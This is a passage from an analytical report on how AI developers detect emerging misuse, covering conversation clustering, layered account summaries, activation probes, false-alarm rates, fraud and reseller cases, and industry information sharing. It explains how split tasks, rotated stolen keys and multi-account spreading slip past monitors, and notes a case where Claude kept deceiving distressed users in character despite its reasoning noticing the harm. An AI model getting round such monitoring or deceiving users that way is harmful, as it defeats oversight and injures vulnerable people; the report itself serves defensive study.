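Anthropic tested Clio in two ways. First, staff read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate, with slightly better results on conversations that the safety systems had flagged. They also checked several thousand cluster assignments and found that about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. Second, the team generated almost 20,000 artificial conversations on 20 known topics to see whether Clio could recover the topics, and it assigned 94% of the conversations correctly. On a similar set about harmful topics, it got 84% right, which Tamkin and colleagues attribute partly to overlapping categories and partly to Claude's reluctance to write or discuss such material.

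For early detection, these tests are too easy. The topics in the first artificial set averaged nearly a thousand conversations each, while a new misuse pattern may have a dozen among millions. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and that it can't prove a pattern is absent.

### How large a sample has to be

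A developer that analyses a random sample first needs the sample to include the pattern at all. If a pattern makes up a fraction *p* of all conversations, one randomly chosen conversation misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* conversations all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that the sample contains at least one example is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The table applies this to a pattern that appears in one in 100,000 conversations. The costs are based on Tamkin and colleagues' estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81 at 2024 prices.

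| Conversations in the sample | Chance of at least one example | Average number of examples | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 | $5 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 | $49 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 3 | $146 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 10 | $488 |

Getting an example into the sample costs little, but recognising it is hard. K-means puts every conversation into some cluster. The cost estimate assumes clusters of about 100 conversations, and one harmful conversation among that many will not affect the cluster's title. The developer would need to analyse about five million conversations to collect 50 examples, which might be enough to form their own cluster.

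This is harder early on, when a warning would be most useful, because the pattern is still rare. Suppose the landlord ring starts with 10 conversations a day on a service that handles 10 million, and the developer samples 100,000 a day. The sample has a 9.5% chance of including at least one of the ring's conversations on any given day, and a 70% chance over the 12 days before a member sells the method. Even then, the developer would probably have only one of the ring's conversations, with nothing to connect it to the others.

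Filtering conversations before sampling them can greatly reduce the sample needed. If the fraud makes up one in 200 conversations about letting flats, a sample of 600 such conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one case. Anthropic did something similar with its election and computer-use runs. But someone has to guess where to look, so filtering suits a new product or a known event better than misuse nobody anticipated.

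### Google's counterpart

Anthropic still uses Clio, according to *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, a help page for its customers. Google researchers have built a counterpart with stricter privacy, described in *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). It also clusters and summarises conversations, but under differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the published result would be almost the same if any one person's data were missing. Google has since applied the system to real requests for making and editing images with its Nano Banana model, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026). Staff could not look at individual images or conversations for that analysis.

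The guarantee limits Urania's value for finding misuse. Because removing one person's data barely changes the results, they can't reveal much about a ring of five accounts, and investigators can't trace the results to anyone. Urania should work better for mass behaviour. Such a system could detect a surge like the one on Grok, where thousands of people asked for the same kind of edit, without staff seeing anyone's pictures.

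### Summarising one account in layers

Clio analyses usage across many users but shows little about each one. Anthropic developed hierarchical summarisation for the same computer-use release to examine individual users in depth. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) illustrates the need for it with a request to click a button on a website. The user might be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that scores each click separately can't distinguish between the two.

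In the first layer, a language model condenses each interaction into a summary of a few hundred tokens (word fragments). An interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and include screenshots. The summary records what the user seemed to want and any real-world effects. Hundreds of summaries then fit into a single request to the model, which writes a second-layer report on the account's overall pattern of use. The report assigns a level of harm and cites the interactions that support it. A reviewer who finds the report worrying reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others before deciding anything.

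This method can find harms that nobody listed. Anthropic gives the summarising model a description of known harms but also tells it to flag anything else that is plainly harmful. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the description did not cover. This was a fairly easy case, since almost anyone would recognise the purchase as dangerous. Fraud that looks like customer service would be harder to detect, and Anthropic has not published an example of the system flagging anything comparable.

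Staff compared first-layer summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the use was harmful. The quality of the second layer is harder to measure. Sumers and colleagues call its reports highly reliable, but staff checked them while reviewing reports that looked worrying, so the checks provide little evidence about harmful accounts whose reports looked innocent. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst behaviour staff found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

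Layered summaries should work well for detecting a service like the Super-AI romance bot, because a report on the operator's account would show flirtation with hundreds of strangers under different names. They would work less well against a careful scam ring that ran one plausible courtship from each of forty accounts. Each account's report might look innocent, and only a comparison across accounts would connect them.

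### Detectors that read the model's activations

Both methods use a language model to read the traffic, which is too slow and expensive to do for every word as it appears. A faster alternative is a probe, a small classifier that uses the activations of the model the user is talking to, which are the numbers that model computes internally while it processes text. The model has to compute these numbers anyway, so a probe adds very little computation and can score every conversation as it happens.

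Google tried using probes to detect hacking requests sent to its Gemini 2.5 Flash model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* calls probes cost-effective but fragile. Probes trained on short texts failed on long ones, and training on long texts cost more than ten times as much for similar results. The team only partly solved the problem of handling jailbreaks and conversations with many turns.

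*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Anthropic combines probes with other classifiers. A probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, where a probe and a separate classifier jointly evaluate them. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial, compared with 0.38% for the first version.

The strongest published result on misuse by users comes from the company Reflection AI. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to recognise hacking misuse in long sessions where a model works with tools. The probe keeps a running memory, so each score takes earlier messages into account. They divided the sessions into more than a million labelled chunks so the probe could learn where in a session the harm occurs. The probe detected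 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text rather than the activations, detected 72.7%. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless sessions.

That comparison probably overstates the probe's performance somewhat. A language model labelled the chunks by answering a series of policy questions, and it left a chunk unlabelled when the verdict depended on an uncertain answer. The test therefore leaves out much of the ambiguous material, where attacks and legitimate security work are hardest to tell apart.

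*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results. The researchers tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals on four small, older models, with 12 families of published jailbreaks. At a target false positive rate of 1%, no detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the families. Thresholds set on curated prompts also worked poorly on real conversations. One detector, set to flag 5% of curated prompts, flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model.

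These weaknesses are easy to overlook because researchers usually summarise a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random attack above a random harmless prompt. One detector had a high AUROC, 0.92, for a family of attacks on Meta's Llama 3 model, but caught only 0.2% of them when its threshold was set for 5% false positives. Most of the attacks scored above most harmless prompts, but below the highest-scoring 5%.

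When the team replaced 200 of the detector's reference examples with ones that resembled the missed attacks, the detector caught all of those attacks, but its average on the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to about 73%. On another model, Mistral, the same change made the detector worse at nearly everything, including the attacks it was meant to help catch. A developer therefore can't add examples of a new pattern and assume that the rest of the detector still works. A crude check that measures only how improbable a prompt's wording is caught every attack in this family on three of the four models, so running several different kinds of detector together is worthwhile.

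All these probes look for harms that somebody has already defined, and they help find new ones only indirectly. Because a probe can score all traffic, it can supply near misses from the whole service instead of a sample.

### False alarms

When misuse is rare, even an accurate detector can also produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 million conversations include 100 harmful ones, again one in 100,000. A detector with 90% sensitivity (the share of harmful conversations that it flags) and a false-positive rate of 0.1% will flag 90 of the harmful conversations and about 10,000 of the harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real. At two minutes per alarm, a single reviewer would need more than eight working weeks to check them all, whereas the landlord fraud in the invented case became common in less than six weeks.

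The next table applies published rates to the same 10 million conversations. It is only a rough guide, because the researchers tested on different material and Alfano and colleagues counted chunks of sessions rather than whole conversations.

| Detector | Harmful conversations flagged, out of 100 | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Example above (90% sensitivity, 0.1% false positives) | 90 | 10,000 |
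| Best average in Tehabsim and colleagues, at a 1% target | 42 | 100,000 |
| Alfano and colleagues, at a 5% limit | 93 | up to 500,000 |

Alfano and colleagues chose difficult harmless sessions for their limit, so ordinary traffic would presumably produce fewer false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues' system would flag about 5,000 of the 10 million conversations. Even if those included all 100 harmful ones, 49 in 50 flags would be false. That system also covers only a few well-defined dangers, such as chemical and biological weapons.

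Running a second detector on the flagged conversations leaves far fewer to review. If it confirms 90% of the real alarms and only 1% of the false ones, 81 real and 100 false alarms remain, which a small team can read in a day. This assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If both learned from similar examples, they will tend to misjudge the same conversations.

Counting alarms by account can work even better. Say the 10 million conversations come from 500,000 accounts with 20 each, and five of those accounts produced all the harmful ones. Each of the five would get about 18 flags. If false alarms were random, we would expect fewer than one harmless account to get three or more. In practice, false alarms cluster in certain accounts. Someone who plays Dungeons & Dragons with Claude every evening may set off the same classifier every time, and so may a security engineer. Still, a few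 hundred such accounts are far easier to sort through than 10,000 scattered conversations, and an analyst who recognises one can often dismiss others like it.

### What usage data cannot show

Some customers' conversations never enter the analysis. The usage statistics in the Clio paper cover only individual users of Claude's free and Pro plans. Anthropic's safety investigations also include part of the traffic from software that connects directly to its models, but they leave out certain accounts, including trusted organisations with zero data retention. A probe could still score a zero-retention conversation while the model answers, but no text would remain afterwards to cluster, summarise or investigate. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule of June 2026 narrowed this gap for its most capable models, but its decision to restore zero retention for some customers partly reopens it.

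Logs can also point to the wrong person. In one case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, an intruder used a company's stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Such activity appears in the logs under the victim's name.

A developer cannot see how people use other companies' models. If a threat actor plans a fraud with one company's model and writes the messages with another's, each developer has only part of the evidence. Developers also get no logs from downloaded models, so a group can perfect a method on its own computers and move to a hosted model only when it wants better quality. The hosted model's developer would then first see the method in its finished form, and any date it recorded for the method's first use would be later than the actual one.

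The last gap is harmful tasks that a user splits into harmless-looking requests. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) introduces about 6,200 transcripts for testing monitors on these tasks and on a separate problem, malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads. Each split task spreads a harmful goal over three to thirteen requests, typically seven. In one example, the model drafts a deceptive email at message 14, agrees to send it at message 25, collects the passwords that come back, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68.

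The researchers tested 17 configurations of monitors. Those that judged the model's actions were good at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.95 on split tasks. But the benchmark also measures whether a monitor's first flag falls between the model's first harmful step and the completion of the goal, and every monitor did poorly at this on split tasks. Bad timing matters less for discovering new patterns than for blocking, since the developer can still learn that a method exists from a flag that comes too late to protect the victim.

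The transcripts are partly artificial, because one language model wrote both the assistant's side and the results of its tools. They also make detection easier than it is in practice, because all the related requests appear in a single conversation. A threat actor who sends seven requests from seven accounts leaves seven transcripts, and a monitor that reads them one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them.

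## Tracing fraud operations across accounts and companies

Threat investigators usually start from a single lead, and they have to connect the accounts behind a scam before anyone can build a detector for the whole pattern.

### From a lead to a known pattern

A biology case in Anthropic's September 2026 report is the clearest published example of the whole process. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. It also blocked every related exchange, so reviewers could have closed the case. But the application suggested that the researchers were civilians while placing the work at a military institute, so staff investigated further. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service.

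Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks that carried the traffic, and informed governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator regained access within days, and work on the platform resumed within weeks from consumer subscriptions under new identities.

Linking the accounts is usually the hardest part of such an investigation. Investigators can compare the accounts' payment details, network addresses and behavior. Payment details are fairly easy to disguise. Anthropic found one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that used virtual payment cards and disposable email addresses. Network addresses can be more revealing. In another case, Anthropic traced an account to an account farm it had already banned, because both used the same proxies (relay computers that hide a user's location).

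But accounts that share an address may have different owners. Anthropic attributes the pool of 5,000 accounts to the Chinese company Alibaba, which it accuses of using Claude's answers to train its own models. Some of the accounts linked to Alibaba also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a developer that treated every account on the network as one actor would have mistaken three companies for one.

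Users' behaviour can help investigators learn things that payment and network details conceal. In a February 2026 case, OpenAI concluded that people who claimed to work for a Hong Kong consultancy were probably in mainland China, partly because they wrote in simplified Chinese characters, while Hong Kong typically uses traditional ones. Linking accounts also brings harmless activity into an investigation. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were building software for attack drones, but eight of the accounts had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

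Logs show what a scammer typed but not what the victim saw, so investigators also look for traces of the scam elsewhere. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a group, probably in Cambodia, that sent bulk text messages to American phone numbers, one of which reached an OpenAI investigator. The messages led to WhatsApp groups in which half a dozen supposed investors discussed their trades. OpenAI's logs showed that the scammers had translated the entire discussion from Chinese in a single block. Investigators needed both pieces of evidence, because the translated text could have been fiction or marketing, and the WhatsApp group didn't show which model had helped to write it.

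After a ban, developers add what they learned to their detectors and watch for the same people to return. OpenAI found that large scam centres very often restart and change some of their habits. When WhatsApp banned one operation's groups, the scammers told their targets that a competitor had falsely reported them. Some Cambodian groups told ChatGPT to leave out em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing, so a detector that relies on punctuation will soon stop working. Detecting the order of the steps in a scam would probably work better, because scammers would have to retrain staff and rewrite scripts to change it.

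### The GTG-15001 dating apps

Anthropic's most detailed fraud case is GTG-15001 (GTG stands for "generative threat group", the company's label for people who misuse AI). An app studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, at least 25,000 people who had talked to them, and about 2.36 million messages.

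A user in the United States swiped through profiles, about three-quarters of which were Claude personas. The rest belonged to real people whom the studio paid for each message, video call and social media follow. These workers did what Claude couldn't, such as appearing live on video when a user grew suspicious. When they sent messages, a smaller model from another company suggested three replies and the worker tapped one. After a limited number of messages, users had to buy more with in-app coins. The studio's software also faked likes and profile visitors, and kept track of users who were starting to doubt that their matches were human.

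The studio hid the scheme from app stores as well. Its developer documentation described a component that changed the app's interface only while Apple or Google was reviewing it. The studio varied the names in each app's code so that the stores' similarity checks would not link the apps. It could also use its own servers to switch off the browser that sent payments to outside processors.

Anthropic considers the GTG-15001 case related to, but larger than, the 2025 Telegram bot that wrote messages for romance scammers. The technique was no more advanced, but the GTG-15001 personas ran by themselves, while scammers who used the bot still had to run their own conversations.

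### Why single conversations looked harmless

Anthropic found that the deception and the payments were not visible in any exchange. The studio's system prompt read like one for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Claude answered in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. Legitimate companion apps also tell the model to stay in character, but their users know that the character is artificial, and the users of these apps did not. The evidence of the deception was in the advertising and on the phone screen, which a model that reads only the conversation can't see.

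The message counts looked normal too. The April figures work out to at most about 94 messages per person, or roughly seven a day, which is ordinary for a dating app. The total was unusual, at about 170,000 messages a day, but the studio spread these across many throwaway accounts.

A detector that reads one conversation at a time must therefore either let these exchanges through or flag companion apps in general, which would give investigators too many false positives. Training it better on conversations would not help much, because the honest and dishonest versions can be identical word for word.

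In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) ran romance-baiting dialogues through three widely used filters: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation API. The filters detected none of them, so adding a standard content filter to a chatbot gives almost no protection against this kind of scam. Developers design such filters mainly for explicit harms such as hate speech, so the result doesn't show how well a developer's own fraud investigators would do.

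Gressel and colleagues also tested how persuasive such a chatbot can be. For a week, 22 participants each exchanged messages with a human and with a language model, believing that both were people. They rated the model as more trustworthy and complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of the human's. The sample was small, and the participants were not losing money to a criminal. But the researchers also interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations and found that 87% of the labour went into making contact and building trust, work that a chatbot can take over.

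Anthropic's description of the case suggests three places where a detector could have found more. One is the system prompt, which instructed the personas never to reveal that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to follow a fixed sequence of conversational stages. Any one of these instructions could appear in an honest role-play app, but the combination is unusual enough to justify looking more closely at the customer.

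A developer could also search Claude's reasoning, the text it produces before it answers, for passages that identify a harm, and send them to investigators even when the final answer looks harmless. In a small number of sampled cases, the reasoning identified the harm but Claude still answered in character. In some of these cases, a user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Anthropic does not say how often such passages occurred, so it's unclear how many conversations a search would need to cover.

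The most promising place to look for signs of fraud is probably the studio's other work. Its staff also had Claude accounts, which they used to build the apps. Anthropic doesn't say where it obtained the developer documentation, but coding sessions are a likely source. A request to hide a payment page from Apple's reviewers is much easier to recognise as fraud than a flirtatious message. If investigators can link the coding accounts to the chat accounts, they can use one suspicious coding session to find thousands of fraudulent conversations that look innocent.

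### Reseller networks

Linking accounts gets much harder when the user is not the developer's customer. A reseller network buys or steals access to a model and passes it on to people the developer can't identify. GTG-15001 got its access through China-based resellers that let it rotate between accounts.

According to Anthropic, resellers open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards. They also buy API keys, the secret codes that let a customer's software use a model. Criminals collect keys that companies accidentally leave in public code or mobile apps, and sell them through brokers. The reseller uses each key until its allowance runs out, then replaces it. Some criminals pose as resellers. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' Anthropic login details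 to sell to other resellers.

These networks undermine any method that summarises one account at a time. One account that appeared to belong to a single user was relaying requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A summary of that account would have described one person with unusually wide interests. The reverse problem arises when one operation spreads its requests over many stolen keys. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on such keys, rotating between them so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners.

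Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind each network that copies its models, then act against all of that organisation's accounts together. This takes longer than banning accounts one by one, but individual bans have little effect on a reseller with spare accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool of accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

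Anthropic can also require users to verify their identity if it suspects resale, and it bans those who fail. This should raise resellers' costs, though criminals already know ways around identity checks. Another group in Anthropic's report sent victims to a fake verification page that relayed the real check, then took over the session once the victim had passed. The group targeted other companies' services, but the method could presumably work against an AI developer too.

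### Missing dates

Published fraud cases rarely include the operation's start date or the date of the first warning. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes two scams, both very likely run from Cambodia. In Date Bait, a fake luxury dating service aimed at Indonesian men, the scammers used both ordinary ChatGPT accounts and an automated chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models and posed as a flirtatious receptionist. In False Witness, scammers targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. They invented at least six law firms, impersonated real lawyers and the FBI's internet crime unit, and charged fees for recovering the lost money.

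OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published on 31 July, covers a network that was probably based in or near the Cambodian town of Poipet. The network combined romance and investment scams with fake gambling bonuses and threats from scammers posing as police officers. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp.

| Operation | First signal | How long it had run |
|---|---|---|
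| GTG-15001 | Not published | Not published; the figures cover two weeks in April 2026 |
| Date Bait | Not published | Not published |
| False Witness | Not published | Not published; the FBI warned about the scam in August 2025 |
| Poipet network | A lead from WhatsApp | Not published |

The detection delay can't be calculated for any of the four cases. GTG-15001 had probably run for much longer than two weeks, since building and disguising more than 20 apps takes time. The FBI's warning shows that False Witness was active about six months before OpenAI published the case, but the scammers may have started using ChatGPT later, and OpenAI may have banned them well before it published. OpenAI describes an earlier romance scam, which it disclosed in February 2025, as newly set up. This is the best hint of early detection in any of these cases, but OpenAI gives no dates for it.

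Developers have some reason to be vague about the first signal, because scammers could use a precise account of it to avoid detection. But the date of the earliest related activity in the logs would reveal very little. If companies published that date and the date of the first warning, outsiders could at least see whether detection was getting faster.

The only first signal that OpenAI published came from WhatsApp. A messaging service can receive complaints from victims and notice when one group contacts hundreds of strangers. OpenAI could see other evidence because the scammers also used ChatGPT for office work. In Poipet, they recorded workers' debts and fines and translated discussions about visas. In Date Bait, they produced daily reports that assigned each victim a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take in the final payment. One user asked for tax advice and gave "scammer" as an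 occupation. In GTG-15001 too, the chats with victims probably revealed less than the work behind them.

The scammers' own records are also OpenAI's main evidence of the damage. They suggest that Date Bait was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and earning thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. Scam centre staff may exaggerate to satisfy a supervisor, so the figures are better evidence of what the operation was trying to do than of what victims lost.

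### Messages that victims paste into chatbots

Potential victims also use chatbots, and their questions could provide early warning too. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that people were using ChatGPT to check for scams millions of times a month. For every scam operation in that report, OpenAI found cases where the model had correctly identified the operation's messages as a scam for a user.

These questions have an advantage over other conversations because the user has already flagged a message as suspicious. In the invented landlord fraud, the ring's conversations with the model looked like an honest letting agent's, but a prospective tenant might paste one of the resulting messages into a chatbot and ask, "is this a scam?" If five unconnected people ask about the same bank details or web address within a week, an analyst has a specific lead and can search the logs for accounts that wrote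 similar text. The method also works when the scammers used another company's model, or no AI at all.

The signal comes only from people who are already suspicious enough to ask, and someone who has fallen in love with a persona may never ask. It also can't arrive until scammers have contacted their first targets. And because a victim's question can contain the same text as a scammer's draft, a classifier trained on scam messages may flag the victim.

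OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams. That ratio is probably too high, because OpenAI can count only the scam use it recognises, and romance scams are hard to recognise. OpenAI hasn't said whether victims' questions have ever started an investigation or have only turned up during one. Investigators could find out by comparing the date of the first question about each known scam with the date of their first lead.

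### The study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic describes its published cases as notable and novel, not typical. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader view of the users the company bans, though it covers hacking rather than fraud. It analyses 832 accounts banned between March 2025 and March 2026, selected from all those banned for hacking in that period because investigators knew enough about what each had done.

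The team summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques described there, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. The team also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, combining the threat the person posed, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm.

The score adds these three parts, whereas traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply them. Multiplying would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. Adding makes more sense for early detection because a new misuse pattern often has no known victims yet. But the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge.

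Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks, and about 67% developed malware. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network they had broken into. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Technical skill and the number of techniques used correlated only weakly with risk (0.28 and 0.27). An espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. The campaign stood out because its operators had set up Claude to carry out many stages of the attack by itself.

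The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers were becoming more dangerous, but accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

Better detection could, in principle, explain the whole increase. Suppose that 1,000 hackers misuse a model in each half-year, and that 500 of them pose a low risk and 500 a medium risk or higher. In the first half-year, the developer catches 200 of the low-risk hackers and 100 of the higher-risk ones, so 33% of those caught pose at least a medium risk. It then improves its detectors for serious attacks, and in the next half-year it catches 200 low-risk hackers again but 255 higher-risk ones. The share rises to 56%, even though the mix of hackers hasn't changed.

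A second bias comes from Anthropic's safety classifiers, which partly determine the risk score and may also have helped to find the accounts. Someone whose methods the classifiers don't recognise is less likely to appear in the study, and might receive too low a score if they did. I would therefore treat the study as good evidence of what hackers who were caught do with Claude, but weak evidence of how hackers in general are changing. The study also doesn't report how long each account was active before its ban, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic was catching people sooner.

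Developers can use leads from outside to check for this bias. If WhatsApp names 40 accounts that belong to scammers, and the developer's own systems had already flagged ten of them, the developer can estimate that it catches roughly a quarter of such accounts. WhatsApp also has blind spots, but they differ from the developer's.

### What sharing between companies adds

OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that threat actors were increasingly using several companies' models. GTG-15001 used Claude to hold the conversations, the smaller model to suggest the paid workers' replies and score the attractiveness of faces, and an image-editing model to make the profile pictures. The company behind the image model would have seen somebody editing portraits, a very common use of such a tool, so it had little chance of discovering the fraud alone. It could act once Anthropic had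 sent it the details.

Anthropic shared its findings directly with the other developers. It also told Apple and Google which identities the studio had used to publish its apps and how the studio had evaded their reviews. It published some technical indicators, including web domains, a proxy address and app package names. Recipients can search for these immediately, without first learning to recognise the scam. But a web domain costs only a few dollars to replace, so indicators lose their value quickly, and Anthropic published these about five months after the activity it measured. Any private warning presumably came sooner, though Anthropic gives no date for it.

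Sharing also matters because a refusal or ban by one developer may send the user to another. The operator of the chikungunya platform automated the switch, so that requests Claude would refuse went to a competitor's model. Unless the competitor receives a warning, it sees a new customer with no history.

The main formal channel for such warnings is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The members signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out the three kinds of information it covers:

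- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them;
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or detecting misuse.

Fraud is not on the list. A reseller's stolen keys would probably count as unauthorised access, but a romance scam that uses paid accounts and needs no jailbreak doesn't clearly fit any of the three categories. The Forum keeps the scope narrow so that teams working on the most serious risks receive only what they need. That is reasonable for biological weapons, but it leaves scam warnings to direct contacts between companies, such as those between OpenAI and WhatsApp. These can be quick, but they depend on one investigator knowing whom to call.

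There is little evidence of what the agreement has achieved. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved their safeguards as a result. The Forum gives no figures for how many warnings members have sent or how quickly anyone acted on them. Just Security points out that the membership includes no start-ups and leaves out SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies.

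### Legal limits on sharing

American competition law restricts what rivals may agree on or tell one another, and AI companies are unsure where the limits are. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, according to the American Action Forum. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that the agencies asked for public comments on possible new guidance in February 2026. A company can request official advice about a specific plan, but the answer often takes months, according to Just Security, and a banned operator can return within days.

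The best-documented case of this uncertainty concerns companies that copy rivals' models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect copying. They remained unsure what they could lawfully share, according to the International Center for Law & Economics, which cites Bloomberg's reporting. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director told a congressional subcommittee that companies need clear guidance on competition and export control law. He also wanted clarity about when the government might have to publish information that companies provide voluntarily.

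The law may not prevent companies from sharing warnings about scams. These sources contain no example of a developer withholding one for legal reasons, and both Anthropic and OpenAI already pass scam indicators to other companies. A list of fraudulent web addresses doesn't reveal a company's prices or future products to its rivals. An agreement among developers to refuse service to the same reseller could be harder to defend, because joint boycotts can violate competition law.

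An article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could protect cooperation on AI safety with a law modelled on the exemption from competition law for sharing cybersecurity information. Such a law would easily cover stolen keys and proxy addresses, because they closely resemble what security companies already exchange. It might not cover the script of a romance scam unless it mentioned fraud explicitly.

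## Monitoring forums, chat groups and marketplaces

A developer that relies on its own logs and on tips from other companies can't detect misuse until it reaches one of them. It can also monitor the forums, chat groups and marketplaces where people trade methods, or pay a firm to do so. In the invented landlord fraud, better monitoring could have cut most of the eight-day delay between the sale in a chat group and the developer's first warning.

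The work usually involves seven steps:

1. Choose which places and languages to cover.
2. Collect posts lawfully, and often enough to catch those that users later delete.
3. Filter out the great majority that have nothing to do with misusing AI.
4. Group near-identical posts, so that a repeated advertisement counts once.
5. Look for methods that a growing number of people are discussing.
6. Test the claimed method on the developer's own model.
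7. Pass the result to the staff who search the logs and repair the safeguards.

### Choosing places and languages

Criminal forums contain a lot of ordinary chat. In *You Might Have Known It Earlier*, Paladini, Ferro and colleagues (2024) filtered 88 million posts from 34 hacker forums for security-related content. The filter kept 0.07% of the posts on one forum and almost 30% on another, so a developer that picks the largest forums may collect mostly talk about sport and video games. It is better to start from a known case. If the landlord script turned up in one chat group, investigators can follow that group's links and look for the seller's other advertisements.

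Any list of forums and channels to monitor soon goes out of date. In January 2026 the FBI seized RAMP, a forum that ransomware groups used, and Rapid7, a security company, describes a collapse of trust and growing fragmentation afterwards. Developers therefore need a way to find new forums and channels. *Binge, Bot, Repeat* (2026) describes a way to find new Telegram channels for pirated video. Software combines words that pirates use into likely channel names, checks which of the channels exist, and keeps those whose earliest visible post is less than a week old. The same method should also find people who sell jailbroken models, since they want customers to find them. It can't find a group that shares its link only in private.

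A developer that monitors only English-language posts will miss a lot. Some scammers in earlier cases worked in Chinese, and much discussion of jailbreaks is in Russian. Machine translation helps, but even a fluent reader can struggle to follow these conversations. *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* (2026) points to three difficulties with cybercrime chats on Discord: the groups are semi-closed, several conversations overlap, and members use expressions that outsiders don't know. Someone who has followed a group for months will understand posts that would confuse a newly hired translator.

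It also helps to choose which places to monitor by the methods discussed there, whatever kind of criminal uses the place. Neves (2026), in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, describes AI methods passing from cybercriminals to violent extremists, partly through people who belong to both groups. For example, Islamic State supporters on the chat platform Rocket.Chat have asked for advice on "dark" language models, which sellers advertise as free of safeguards. Neves infers from AI companies' hiring and policies that they mostly handle cybercrime and extremism separately. A team that watches only hacking forums could then miss when a method spreads to a second group of users.

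### Open places, closed groups and hired firms

Reading open forums takes few resources and is fairly safe, but the people there know that outsiders are collecting their posts. Bossi, Saccani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* that this has driven valuable information into private spaces. To follow people there, a developer needs an account with a believable identity, and a private group may expect the developer to contribute something.

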